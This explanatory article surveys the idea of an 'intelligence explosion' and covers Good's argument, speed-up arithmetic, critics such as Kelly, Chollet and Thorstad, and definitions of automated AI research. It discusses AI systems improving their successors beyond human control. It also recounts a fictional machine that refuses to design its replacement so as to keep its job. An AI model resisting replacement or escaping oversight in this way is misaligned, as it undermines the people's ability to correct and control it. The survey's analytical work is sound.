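# The term "intelligence explosion" and how far automated AI research could speed up AI progress

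## The phrase "intelligence explosion" and the claim behind it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI and produce better systems, which then improve AI even faster. The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, introduced the term in 1965. The idea remained speculative for decades. By 2026 leading AI companies were handing a growing share of their research to their own models, which made it fairly practical to ask whether advances that now take years could arrive within months, weeks or even days if machines did all of the research.

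Authors use the term loosely, and some dislike it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, gives the most usable definition: an AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that fits years of advances into months or less. Good set no threshold, and neither do Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, because they think any exact cut-off would be "fairly arbitrary".

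### Good's argument

In a short paragraph of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argues, such a machine could design better machines than people can. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He concludes that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

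This implies, but does not state, that the process repeats. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) spells out the repetition as a chain in which one AI system creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better than its maker at intellectual work, including making AI.

Good answered two objections. The first came from a science fiction story in which a machine refused to design its replacement because it did not want to lose its job. Good replied that the machine could improve itself instead, by acquiring new equipment. The second came from B. V. Bowden, who had argued on British television that nobody needs a machine as clever as a person because it is easier to have children. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intellect would be a poor investment, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for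 twice the cost.

Good's conclusion depends heavily on that guess about cost, and he gave no argument for it. More generally, a chain of ever-better machines may produce little total improvement. If every improvement were half the size of the one before, the chain could run forever, with each machine surpassing its maker, yet the total improvement would never exceed twice the first. The outcome depends on how large each improvement is compared with the last, and Good gives no figure for that. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, calls this quantity the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further a machine improves by using its improved thinking to improve itself.

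The 1965 paper doesn't give a speed either. Good came closest in an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), where he explained in an endnote that "explosive" meant far faster than anything that had happened before in any science, and expected fields such as medicine to make "giant strides every month". He estimated that the first machine would cost perhaps a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars for each neuron of a simulated brain, but said almost nothing about what later machines would cost or who would manufacture the new equipment. The 1962 essay also considered whether machine intelligence might have a ceiling, and Good thought it "odds on" that it had none. An editor of the volume was less sure, and added a note that some scientific problems might hold up even a very good artificial intelligence for a very long time.

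His dates were wrong. In 1962 he guessed 1978 as the date for an ultraintelligent machine, and in 1965 he thought one was more likely than not before the end of the century. The missed dates don't refute the mechanism he described, but they are a reason for some caution about his claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

### Four claims in one phrase

Someone who predicts an intelligence explosion is usually asserting four things together:

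1. AI systems can do AI research.
2. When they do, AI progress gets faster.
3. Each gain speeds up the next, so that progress keeps accelerating.
4. The result, within a short time, is AI far beyond human ability.

The earlier of these claims can be true without the later ones. AI can already do some AI research, and the dispute is over how much. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a company delegating more and more of its development work to its models, but says of a system that designs its own successor unaided that "we are not there yet" and that it is "not inevitable". Whether automation makes progress faster is a separate question. Jack Clark of Anthropic predicted only that speedup in an interview for Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), saying progress will "speed up in coming years rather than stay the same, or diminish". A person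 can agree with Clark and still expect nothing dramatic. For example, if automation doubled the pace of AI research but never raised it further, ten years of progress would take five.

Progress keeps accelerating only if better AI shortens the wait for the next improvement by more than the growing difficulty of research lengthens it. Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes. In a "fizzle", each further gain in ability requires so much more computing that self-improvement slows to a stop. In a "combustion", growth picks up gradually as machines take on more of the world's mental work, and people have some chance to react. The machine's ability shoots up only in the "explosion". Ord uses "recursive self-improvement", the usual technical name for the feedback loop, for all three outcomes, so if someone reports that it has begun, any of the three could be under way.

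Years of progress could be compressed into months even if progress did not keep accelerating. Davidson and colleagues point out that replacing human researchers with machines might make progress much faster in a single jump, after which the pace stays constant, and they would still call that an intelligence explosion. A jump to twenty times the old pace would fit a year of progress into less than three weeks without any runaway feedback. So a sceptic about runaway feedback still has to say how big the initial jump could be.

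The claim about AI far beyond human ability also requires room above the human level and gains of the right kind. Davidson and colleagues estimate that better software alone could multiply the effective computing power behind AI by about ten trillion before it hit physical limits, which they equate to roughly four leaps the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. That comparison assumes that ability keeps rising with effective computing power as it has in recent years. Ord worries that many of the mathematical models track only how efficiently AI runs. These models describe a "labour explosion", a vast number of researchers about as good as today's. They can't show whether a million competent researchers would be equivalent to one mind beyond any human.

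Researchers split along these lines. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, most from leading AI companies and universities. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 of the transcripts contain doubts about explosive growth. One company researcher complained of an "all or nothing view" and expected something "much more gradual". The sample was small and far from random (182 people were invited, and some participants were recruited by recommendation), and the models of mid-2025 were much weaker than those of late 2026. The interviews are decent evidence that some informed people accept the early claims and doubt the later ones, but poor evidence of how many do.

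### How a company makes an AI system

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, and training sets those numbers. Researchers start with ideas for improving a model, such as changing the learning algorithm or using a different mixture of data. Most ideas are useless, and trying each one at full size would cost far too much. Researchers therefore first train small models with and without the change, then judge whether the benefit is likely to hold at a larger scale.

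The ideas that hold up go into the main training run. Thousands of specialised chips process enormous amounts of text and other data, adjusting the model's numbers so that it predicts the data a little better each time. According to Chan and colleagues, this can take three months or more. In further training, which developers call post-training, the model learns from good examples or attempts mathematics and programming problems that a computer can mark, and the training process reinforces whatever worked. Developers increasingly seek improvements from this stage, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of that year's International AI Safety Report. The company then tests what the model can do and how it misbehaves, and puts it to use, often inside the company first.

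Automated AI research would have to cover all of this, including writing the code and judging which experiments are worth funding.

Nearly every stage uses compute, the computing power needed for experiments, training and running finished models. A company with a fixed stock of chips has to divide them among these uses, and automated researchers need chips too. To make more progress, the company can get more or better chips, or it can raise software efficiency, the amount of AI capability that a given amount of compute yields.

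Software improvements take effect much faster than hardware improvements. A better algorithm can go into the next training run, and a post-training improvement can be used even sooner. Davidson and colleagues estimate that a new chip technology takes many months to pass through the factories before enough chips exist to matter. A new chip factory takes years to build. Good's machine, which would improve itself by acquiring new equipment, would have faced similar delays. Software is therefore much more likely to be the way years of progress fit into weeks, if that ever happens, and most recent work concentrates on a software intelligence explosion, in which all the acceleration comes from better algorithms, data and code while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed.

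### Measuring the compression

A speed-up factor, such as "ten times faster", is the pace of AI progress divided by a baseline pace, usually that of the present day, and it is meaningful only if the baseline is stated. Chan and colleagues take as their baseline an estimate that software improvements alone double training efficiency about every four and a half months, so that after that time developers can train a model of the same ability with half the compute. At that pace, efficiency rises about sixfold in a year. The table shows how the doubling time and the yearly gain change as the speed-up factor rises.

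| Speed-up factor | Time for one baseline year of progress | Time for training efficiency to double |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | one year | four and a half months |
| 10 | about five weeks | about two weeks |
| 52 | one week | two and a half days |
| 365 | one day | nine hours |

The choice of baseline matters because the pace of AI progress has already changed. One common measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. Chan and colleagues note that the time horizon used to double roughly every seven months but has doubled about every three months since 2024. By this one measure, AI progress is already a little over twice as fast as it was. Automated research need not be the cause, since spending on chips grew enormously over the same years.

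An intelligence explosion is a speed-up in AI progress, which is easily confused with faster progress in general. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a century of technological progress in a few years, a claim that covers weapons, medicine and industry. Good's monthly giant strides were also about this broader progress. It might follow from an intelligence explosion, but a drug trial still takes as long as the patients take to respond. Chan and colleagues accept that even AI superior to people in all areas might not speed up technology very much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

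The date a milestone arrives also doesn't determine how much AI progress sped up. A milestone that arrives one year from now might have been ten years away at the baseline rate, with progress running ten times faster, or it might have been only one year away at the baseline rate. So a forecast that very capable AI will come soon is not by itself a forecast of an intelligence explosion.

Reaching a high pace of progress is much easier than sustaining it. Chan and colleagues work through a case in which machines do all AI research, nothing else slows it down, and each doubling of efficiency takes about 76% as long as the one before. The pace passes ten times today's after about 17 months. Efficiency doubles nine times in those months, which would take about 40 months at today's pace, so the average speedup over the whole period is only about 2.4 times. To get ten years of progress in a year,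 AI research would have to average ten times today's pace for the entire year. Duration matters even more at higher speeds. A pace 365 times today's would produce one year of progress if it lasted a day and about thirty years of progress if it lasted a month, provided that thirty years' worth of improvements remained to be found.

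## Why critics object to the phrase, and why others keep it

Doubling times and speed-up factors can be calculated without the word "explosion", and some people would rather drop it. They object that the phrase sounds like science fiction, treats intelligence as one measurable thing, or suggests something instant and endless. Most people who dislike the phrase also doubt the process it names, but these are separate objections, because the process could happen whatever it is called.

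### Magic and science fiction

Kelly (2017), a technology writer and a founding editor of *Wired*, argued that the fear of a superhuman AI takeover depends on assumptions with no evidence behind them, which makes it "more akin to a religious belief". He called one of those assumptions "thinkism", the idea that only a shortage of thinking power holds progress back, and remarked that people who treat thinking as a "magic super ingredient" tend to be people who like to think. He pointed out that nobody can work out how a cell ages just by thinking about it. Somebody has to run experiments, which can't go faster than the processes in the cells.

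François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, published an essay in 2017 arguing against the idea of an intelligence explosion. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) quoted and answered much of it in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). In the quoted passages, Chollet complains that believers treat intelligence as a superpower with "almost supernatural capabilities", and gives the 2014 film *Transcendence* as an example.

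Yudkowsky replied that this is a good description of a human being from a chimpanzee's point of view. He imagined showing someone in 1517 the design of a modern air conditioner. They wouldn't recognise it as a way to cool a house, because they wouldn't know how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. So a real method can look like magic to people who lack the relevant science. He granted that the popular image is annoying. When he tells drivers that he works on AI, about half of them mention Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. But he thought this image had no bearing on whether an intelligence explosion is possible.

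The air conditioner example answers Chollet fairly well but Kelly less well. People learned how gases behave by doing many experiments, the slow step that Kelly thinks believers in an intelligence explosion forget. His point is much stronger for biology than for AI research, where the experiments run on computers, though someone still has to run them.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, kept the phrase but tried to make it less mysterious. In the *From AGI to Superintelligence* chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he describes a scenario with "no sci-fi required", because the machines only have to do a job that people already do: read the literature, think of an idea, write the experiment, interpret the result, and start again. He notes that some of the most important advances of the previous decade were very simple changes, one of them little more than a corrected mistake.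 By his estimate, human researchers were already roughly tripling the efficiency of algorithms every year. Ten years at that rate would multiply efficiency by about 100,000, and he thinks automated researchers could probably make that much progress in one year.

That argument involves no magic, even if a reader disputes every number in it. But the same essay opens with the hydrogen bomb and later imagines a small civilisation of billions of superintelligent machines, so readers have reason to be reminded of science fiction. Journalists also struggle to separate the idea from science fiction. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* begins with *The Matrix* and *The Terminator*, then explains that the underlying mechanism is a serious concern even though the films are fiction.

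Some of the phrase's bad reputation belongs to the related word "singularity". Ord uses "intelligence explosion" in his title but objects to "singularity", which he says futurists often use with "an almost mystical undertone". In his own paper, "singularity" means only a point where a curve in a mathematical model goes to infinity. Kelly's remark about religion was aimed at a whole set of beliefs about superhuman AI, not just the intelligence explosion.

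### What researchers make of the term

Critics also make a practical complaint that serious people stop listening when they hear the phrase. The interviews by Field and colleagues offer more direct evidence on this than anything the critics provide. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and followed a guide with 14 core questions. The interviewers promised anonymity to the participants, who included seven researchers at leading AI companies, four who had left such companies and nine academics.

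When the term came up, the interviewers defined it as AI developing more advanced AI, faster and better each time, until the process sustains itself and no longer needs people. The wording in the question guide went further and described growth "beyond our comprehension". Both versions require much more than the definition Chan and colleagues use, which is only that years of advances happen in months or less. Someone could reject what the interviewers described and still expect what Chan and colleagues describe, so the doubts about explosive growth in 16 of the transcripts may not apply to the weaker definition.

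The participants used "intelligence explosion", "takeoff", "singularity" and "recursive improvement" to mean roughly the same thing. All but two were comfortable discussing, or at least speculating about, an intelligence explosion. The two exceptions, a postdoctoral fellow and a PhD student from a neighbouring science, disliked the term, but the paper doesn't give their reasons. A research scientist at a leading company defended even "singularity", saying that "though it is mocked, the term singularity is good". The scientist compared it to an event horizon, the boundary of a black hole, because they could not see what lay beyond the creation of something that improves itself so quickly.

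Two out of 25 is not many, but the way participants were recruited made a low number likely. Field and colleagues found seven by searching the literature for phrases such as "intelligence explosion" and "recursive self-improvement", eight through conference workshops on related subjects, and ten through recommendations and professional contacts. A researcher who finds the phrase ridiculous has a good reason to ignore an invitation to talk about it, and 157 of the 182 people invited did not take part. Dislike of the term is probably more common among AI researchers in general than among those interviewed.

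The interviews do contain clear reports of dismissal, nearly all in universities. Every participant at a leading company described regular internal discussion of AI that improves AI, and several said their leaders encouraged it. One of these participants thought that an academic who raised the subject might lose funding. A PhD student spoke of the risk of "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a professor said scepticism was part of academic culture, where people who don't criticise seem not to know enough. A professor from China reported that readers on Weibo, a Chinese social network, didn't believe an intelligence explosion was possible.

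In these accounts, though, people are mocking the idea, not the phrase. Nobody reported that a colleague would have listened to the same idea under another name. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) lists three explanations that participants gave for the split between companies and universities. They said that believers tend to go and work at the companies, that people inside the companies have watched their own systems exceed expectations, and that the companies have every incentive to exaggerate because they answer to investors. None of these explanations involves vocabulary, and a professor who suspects a company of hype will probably still suspect it whatever it calls the process.

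Field also found that the participants accepted that AI can improve AI development. They disagreed about the "recursive" part, meaning whether the improvements compound into a runaway process, and how soon, which changing the name wouldn't settle. The most common reason for doubting that this would happen soon was that general intelligence may need a breakthrough, for example in memory, creativity or the ability to tell good ideas from bad ones. Of the 21 participants who clearly addressed the question, 12 expected existing trends to continue until AI could match human AI researchers.

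All of this is interview testimony about how people react. It makes it reasonable to guess that the phrase causes dismissal, but it can't establish that. Field and colleagues did not test the effect of the wording by describing the same scenario to different people under different names. A researcher could give half of a group of readers an account of an "intelligence explosion" and the other half the same account with a plainer label, then ask both halves how likely and how serious the scenario seemed.

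### Whether intelligence is one thing

For his second objection, Kelly asked readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a parrot, an octopus, a squirrel and a gorilla. Nobody can, because animals are good at different things. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could. Kelly concluded that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept, and that people should expect many new varieties of mind instead of one mind rising higher and higher. He suggested imagining "a Cambrian explosion rather than a nuclear explosion", referring to the period when most of the main groups of animals first appeared.

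Vinding goes further in *When Machines Improve Machines* and related writing, arguing that there is no special thing called intelligence, only a large collection of tools, some of them inside the head. He compares intelligence to a country's economic output, a single number that is very informative but depends on countless separate things. He observes that people don't usually fear that a country's output will suddenly explode once it passes a certain level, and he suspects that many worries about AI come from treating intelligence as more unified than it is.

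Chollet tried to prove something similar with mathematics. In passages that MIRI quotes, he says that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence" and cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no problem-solving method beats random chance across all possible problems. In his view, the intelligence of any species, whether octopus or human, is specialized for its own way of life.

Yudkowsky answered with an example about predicting the flips of a coin that may be biased. Imagine a program that always gives heads a 73% chance. If the coin really does land heads 73% of the time, no program can do better, but for most other coins it does badly. A second program uses a rule named after the mathematician Laplace. After M heads and N tails, it sets the chance that the next flip will be heads at

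(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

Laplace's rule gives a one-half chance of heads before any flips, five sixths after four heads and no tails, and about two thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. Within a couple of hundred flips, it predicts the 73% coin almost as well as the program built for that coin, and it can also learn the bias of any other coin. A person is more general still. If the flips repeat heads, tails, tails, a person soon notices the pattern and predicts each flip with near certainty, while Laplace's rule settles on a one-third chance of heads for every flip.

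The theorem is still true. If every possible sequence of flips were equally likely, none of these predictors would beat guessing. But in a world like that, a thousand heads in a row would not help predict the next flip, and the actual world isn't like that. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made the same point. He called the theorem trivial and said that using it to establish limits on AI was "not a promising sign", although he found some valuable criticisms elsewhere in Chollet's essay.

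Yudkowsky's example shows that one mind can be more general than another, which refutes the argument from the theorem. But it doesn't provide a scale for measuring intelligence, and the critics are right that we need one to say that a machine has become twice as intelligent or that its intelligence is growing exponentially.

Thorstad (2024), a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. The best chips had about 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence rose in proportion to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, which hardly anyone believes. He cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil, where exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in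 performance. He invited believers in an intelligence explosion to name a measure of performance that grows exponentially, and said nobody had supplied a plausible one.

There is now a candidate measure, the time horizon, which the evaluation organisation METR introduced in 2025, after Thorstad's paper. Its repeated doubling is exponential growth in a measure of performance, and it counts against Kelly's 2017 statement that he could find no sign of AI doubling in power at regular intervals. But it doesn't settle the argument about intelligence, because nobody knows how much cleverer a system has to be to finish a task twice as long.

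Many people who model an intelligence explosion have stopped trying to measure intelligence and track efficiency instead, so Ord would call the result an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion. He grants that this avoids the "extremely thorny issues" of measuring intelligence. He regards such models as something like a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and presumably would. The definition used by Chan and colleagues also avoids the problem, because it refers to the pace of AI progress and sets no level of intelligence. Someone who agrees with Kelly about the squirrels can still ask whether training efficiency might one day double every two weeks.

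Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, agree with Kelly that intelligence is not a single quantity, but they keep the phrase and give it another meaning. They think the idea of one huge mind improving itself is almost certainly wrong. For them, an intelligence explosion happens when a new kind of group starts to think together. Their examples from the past are the growth of primate social groups, human language, and the institutions that writing made possible. They note that a Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts didn't understand what the accounts did for the economy, but the system as a whole worked.

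Evans and colleagues find something similar inside AI models. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models that reason at length before answering, produce what look like debates in which different points of view are questioned and checked. After deliberately strengthening these debates, the researchers concluded that the debates explain the models' advantage on hard problems. Citing this finding and the many ways people and AI agents now work together, Evans and colleagues write that the intelligence explosion "is already here".

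Evans and colleagues use the phrase without implying any particular speed, such as years of AI progress fitting into months, because their sense of it covers language and writing, which transformed human thought over thousands of years. Their argument doesn't count against a fast process either, because the workforce that Chan and colleagues imagine, equivalent to at least millions of top researchers, would itself be a society. Yudkowsky had told Chollet that whether a system is a hundred agents or one makes little practical difference if it behaves coherently as a whole. Getting millions of agents to do so might be hard, and the research on human teams that Evans and colleagues recommend could help.

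### Fast without being instant or endless

Some people who expect an intelligence explosion have described one that is almost instant. Thorstad reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, called a takeoff "fast" if it took minutes, hours or days and "moderate" if it took months or years, and thought it highly likely to be one or the other. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in seven and a half months, reaches a thousand times its starting level just before the eighteenth month, and becomes infinite at eighteen months.

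Thorstad's target is the claim that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it is far beyond people, perhaps by as much as people are beyond mice, and that this will cause a complete break in human history. He thinks so extraordinary a claim needs extraordinary evidence, and he gives four further reasons for doubt:

- Good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs, after adjusting for inflation, and by the 2000s it led to less than one.
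- One slow step can hold up a whole process, however fast the other steps become.
- Physical limits get in the way. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom.
- Intelligence seems to grow more slowly than the computing power behind it.

Thorstad also finds the arguments on the other side weak. The philosopher David Chalmers defended the idea that more intelligent designers build proportionally more intelligent systems by comparing Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person. Thorstad objects that this is a single example from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at designing machines, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been cleverer than he was without being able to design a computer. Thorstad accepts several of Bostrom's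 suggestions for how AI might improve quickly at first, but sees no reason to think the improvement would last.

This is a strong case against growth that continues until machines are thousands of times more intelligent than people, but a much weaker one against AI research making years of progress in months. Thorstad illustrates the problem of slow steps with an algorithm in which nine-tenths of the work can be sped up and the rest cannot, so the whole algorithm can never run more than ten times faster. If AI research had the same limit, a year of progress could still take as little as five weeks. Thorstad sets aside some weaker economic claims, which he considers highly contentious but worth taking seriously.

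Ord's best historical example is population. A famous 1960 model predicted that the world's population would reach infinity by 2026. Instead, growth slowed, and the United Nations projection he cites has the population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100. Ord expects something similar to happen with any intelligence explosion. He isn't sure anyone in the field believes in literally infinite growth, and he says that even if the curve fits reality only briefly, it could still cover a very large range of abilities.

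The effect of the growth depends heavily on where it stops. Eleven billion people is about seven times the world population in 1900. If AI software could become only seven times more efficient, the total gain would equal little more than one year of progress at the pace Chan and colleagues take as their baseline. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate that software could improve by a factor of about ten trillion, which would equal roughly sixteen years of progress. This comparison is rough because the two sets of figures don't measure exactly the same thing, but sixteen years of progress in one or two years would matter a great deal even if progress then stopped.

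People who expect an intelligence explosion often say it would be neither instant nor endless. Aschenbrenner writes in Situational Awareness that a million times more researchers would not make research a million times faster, because they would share limited computing power for experiments. He therefore doesn't expect an "overnight" explosion, and he accepts that the process can't sustain itself indefinitely. Field also expects physical limits to prevent unlimited growth. The word "explosion" hardly implies endless growth, since a real explosion ends when it runs out of fuel.

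Another objection is that feedback loops are common and rarely explode. Vinding quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who pointed out in 2010 that Intel uses computers to design chips, and those chips go into better computers that help design better chips. Intel did not pull far ahead of the rest of the world, and its growth slowed as it got larger. Chan and colleagues mention the same loop in chip design, but they think AI may differ because it could take over a growing share of the research, so that each improvement speeds up more of the work that leads to the next one. Naam's example shows that a feedback loop isn't enough by itself to cause an explosion. His opponents can agree with that, but they still have to show that the loop in AI research is strong enough.

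### Why others keep it

The best-known recent use of the phrase is in the title of the September 2026 paper by Chan and 21 colleagues, who include Hinton and Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They define the phrase and use it without defending it against critics.

Their title suggests one reason to keep the phrase. It asks what happens if automating AI research *triggers* an intelligence explosion, which treats automation as a possible cause and the explosion as a possible effect. A company could automate most of its research and find that progress only doubled, so people who want to discuss the more dramatic possibility need a name for it other than "automation". "Explosion" also conveys, better than most alternatives, that each improvement could help bring about the next.

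The other reason is that the speed itself could be dangerous. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI might speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to patients one at a time. If AI progress became ten times faster, the harm from new viruses could speed up much more than the protection from vaccines. A name that suggests sudden force gives some warning of this. But the researchers in the Field interviews didn't seem to need the warning, since 20 of the 25 named automating AI research, under that plain description, as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

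The press took the September paper seriously. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, a report for Axios, and Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, for The Next Web, both put the phrase in their headlines, and neither treated the subject as science fiction. Stan kept the authors' "could" throughout, but Olson overstated their certainty by writing that self-improving models "will create" an intelligence explosion. Further down, under the label "Reality check", Olson explains that the authors consider it far from certain.

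This coverage is weak evidence that the phrase does no harm, because the paper's authors were newsworthy in themselves. Olson pointed out the Turing Award winners among them and devoted a passage to Hinton's participation. A PhD student who used the phrase in a seminar might get a very different reception.

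## Describing the same process as the automation of AI research

That PhD student could describe the same process without the phrase by listing the tasks that make up AI research, working out what share of them machines do, and asking how much faster AI improves as a result. A skeptic can then say which part they doubt. For example, a company's records may show that machines write most of its code, but not that its models improve any faster.

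### Research as a list of tasks

Drexler (2019) presented an early version of this approach in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, a set of workshop slides from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He called research and development "a bunch of tasks to automate" and said that automating AI research would lead to "recursive technology improvement". He argued that if AI will eventually be able to take over any human task, it will eventually take over the parts of AI research that people still do, since those are human tasks too. The conclusion depends entirely on that assumption, and the argument implies nothing about how fast this would happen or which tasks would go first.

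Drexler argued against the idea of a single machine that rewrites itself. AI development consists of loosely connected jobs, such as devising training methods, writing benchmarks (standard tests), searching for better network designs and designing chips, and none of them requires a system that can do everything. He also thought self-modification would usually be worse engineering. A company that makes self-driving cars can pool its whole fleet's experience, train a better driving system centrally, test it and send it to every car, whereas a car that modified itself would learn only from its own trips. Automated research wouldn't need an all-purpose agent that transforms itself, though it might one day produce one.

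Drexler kept the phrase "intelligence explosion" and argued that automated research was the most direct way to get one. He thought the image of a self-rewriting machine had encouraged complacency, and cited the 2017 essays by Chollet and Kelly as examples. Someone who believes that nothing dramatic can happen before such a machine exists, and finds the machine far-fetched, has little reason to worry as companies automate one ordinary research task after another. Kelly's point about slow experiments still stands, though, because it applies to many separate systems as much as to one.

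Drexler expected specialised systems to do specialised jobs, but in 2023 he acknowledged that large language models had shown how one general system could do many of them, so all-purpose agents might be easier to build than he had thought. His distinction between the system that does the research and the system under development has held up better. When Anthropic imagines its Claude models improving Claude, it describes agents that build and train new models rather than a running model that edits itself.

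In August 2021 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed another name, "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", or PASTA, in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*. It means AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. Karnofsky wanted to get rid of "unnecessary baggage" from the debate over artificial general intelligence. PASTA could be one system or many, with some writing papers, others checking them for errors, and "manager" systems assigning the work.

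PASTA covers all of science, so it is much broader than automated AI research, but the feedback loop that interested Karnofsky depends on AI. More ideas, including ideas for better and cheaper PASTA systems, lead to more PASTA systems, which have more ideas. He thought these systems might or might not set off an intelligence explosion by editing their own minds. Even if they didn't, being as good as people at making more PASTA systems could be enough for explosive progress, because the supply of human minds would no longer limit it.

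Karnofsky apologised in a footnote for the new name's acronym. One reader told him that it sounded silly and would be hard to pitch to newcomers, and suggested "R&D automation" instead.

### Definitions that someone could check

Drexler and Karnofsky did not say how to tell when machines had taken over AI research, but later authors have tried to. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, introduced the term ASARA, short for "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation", for systems that could substitute for any remote research worker at a leading AI company. Eth and Davidson then use an economic model to study whether ASARA would set off a software intelligence explosion.

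That definition doesn't specify a price or a number of copies. Davidson later used the same term, in work with Tom Houlden, for AI that can replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which amounts to 900 times the thinking per researcher. A system that could do every job but cost too much to run in such numbers would meet only the earlier definition. Cunningham (2026) quotes both versions in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

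*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, divides the automation of AI research into stages. A "superhuman coder" can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading company does, much faster and more cheaply. A "superhuman AI researcher" can do the whole job of the best human researcher, also faster, and cheaply enough for a company to run many copies. A company that had only superhuman coders could still have to wait for people to decide which experiments are worth running.

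The scenario's next stage, the "superintelligent AI researcher", is much harder to define precisely. This system is ahead of the superhuman researcher by twice the gap between the superhuman researcher and an automated version of a typical company researcher, and nobody has a way to measure that gap.

In April 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra defined three milestones by imagining a whole field of work without its people or without its AI, rather than by comparing an AI system with a person. AI reaches "adequacy" when some progress would continue without any people, "parity" when losing the AI would slow progress more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when progress would speed up without the people. Suppose that removing the people would cut a company's progress by 90%, and removing the AI would cut it by 60%. The AI has then reached adequacy but not parity. If the figures later became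 50% and 95%, it would have passed parity.

The two percentages don't have to add up to 100, because people and machines make each other more productive. Cotra's example is farming, where yields would probably fall by well over 90% without machinery and by 100% without people. Her example of supremacy is chess, where a human partner now adds nothing to a strong program.

Earlier in the year, she had similarly defined full automation of AI research as the point at which the leading company could fire all its technical staff and progress would slow by less than 25%. She admitted that the figure was arbitrary. This definition is also looser than requiring AI to do every task as well as people do.

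Two researchers at METR, who helped write a 2026 paper on the economics of the feedback loop, ask whether the loop is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration". This means that AI progress would keep speeding up with no growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. Nobody can observe this directly while companies keep buying chips, so it has to be calculated.

| Milestone | What it requires | What an observer could test |
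|---|---|---|
| ASARA, in the original version | AI can substitute for any remote research worker at a leading AI company | Whether AI succeeds in every such role |
| Superhuman coder | AI does all the coding of the best engineer, much faster and more cheaply | Coding trials against top engineers |
| Superhuman AI researcher | AI does the whole job of the best researcher, faster and in many copies | Long research projects, including the choice of what to study |
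| Adequacy | Some progress continues without people | Whether research stops when the people leave |
| Parity | Losing the AI hurts more than losing the people | The size of the slowdown in each case |
| Supremacy | Progress is faster without people | Whether the pace rises when the people leave |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | Progress keeps speeding up with outside inputs held constant | How strongly research responds to better AI, and how fast it gets harder |

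These events could be years apart. Cotra warns that if someone expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple how long they expect to wait. Still, a forecaster can put a date and a probability on any of them. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%, up from about 15%. The author calls such guesses unstable, but by 2029 people will be able to check whether it happened, if they agree on what full automation means.

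### The quarrel over "recursive self-improvement"

"Recursive self-improvement" sounds drier than "intelligence explosion", and AI companies use it in official documents. But tone isn't the only problem, since people now argue over what "recursive self-improvement" means.

Cunningham collected definitions from 28 publications, from Good's 1965 paper to mid-2026. Most of the terms appear only once. The ones that caught on often have several meanings. The economist William Nordhaus says a "singularity" starts when economic growth passes 20% a year, which would double the economy in a little under four years. Robin Hanson, another economist, describes a singularity in which the economy could double every week to every month.

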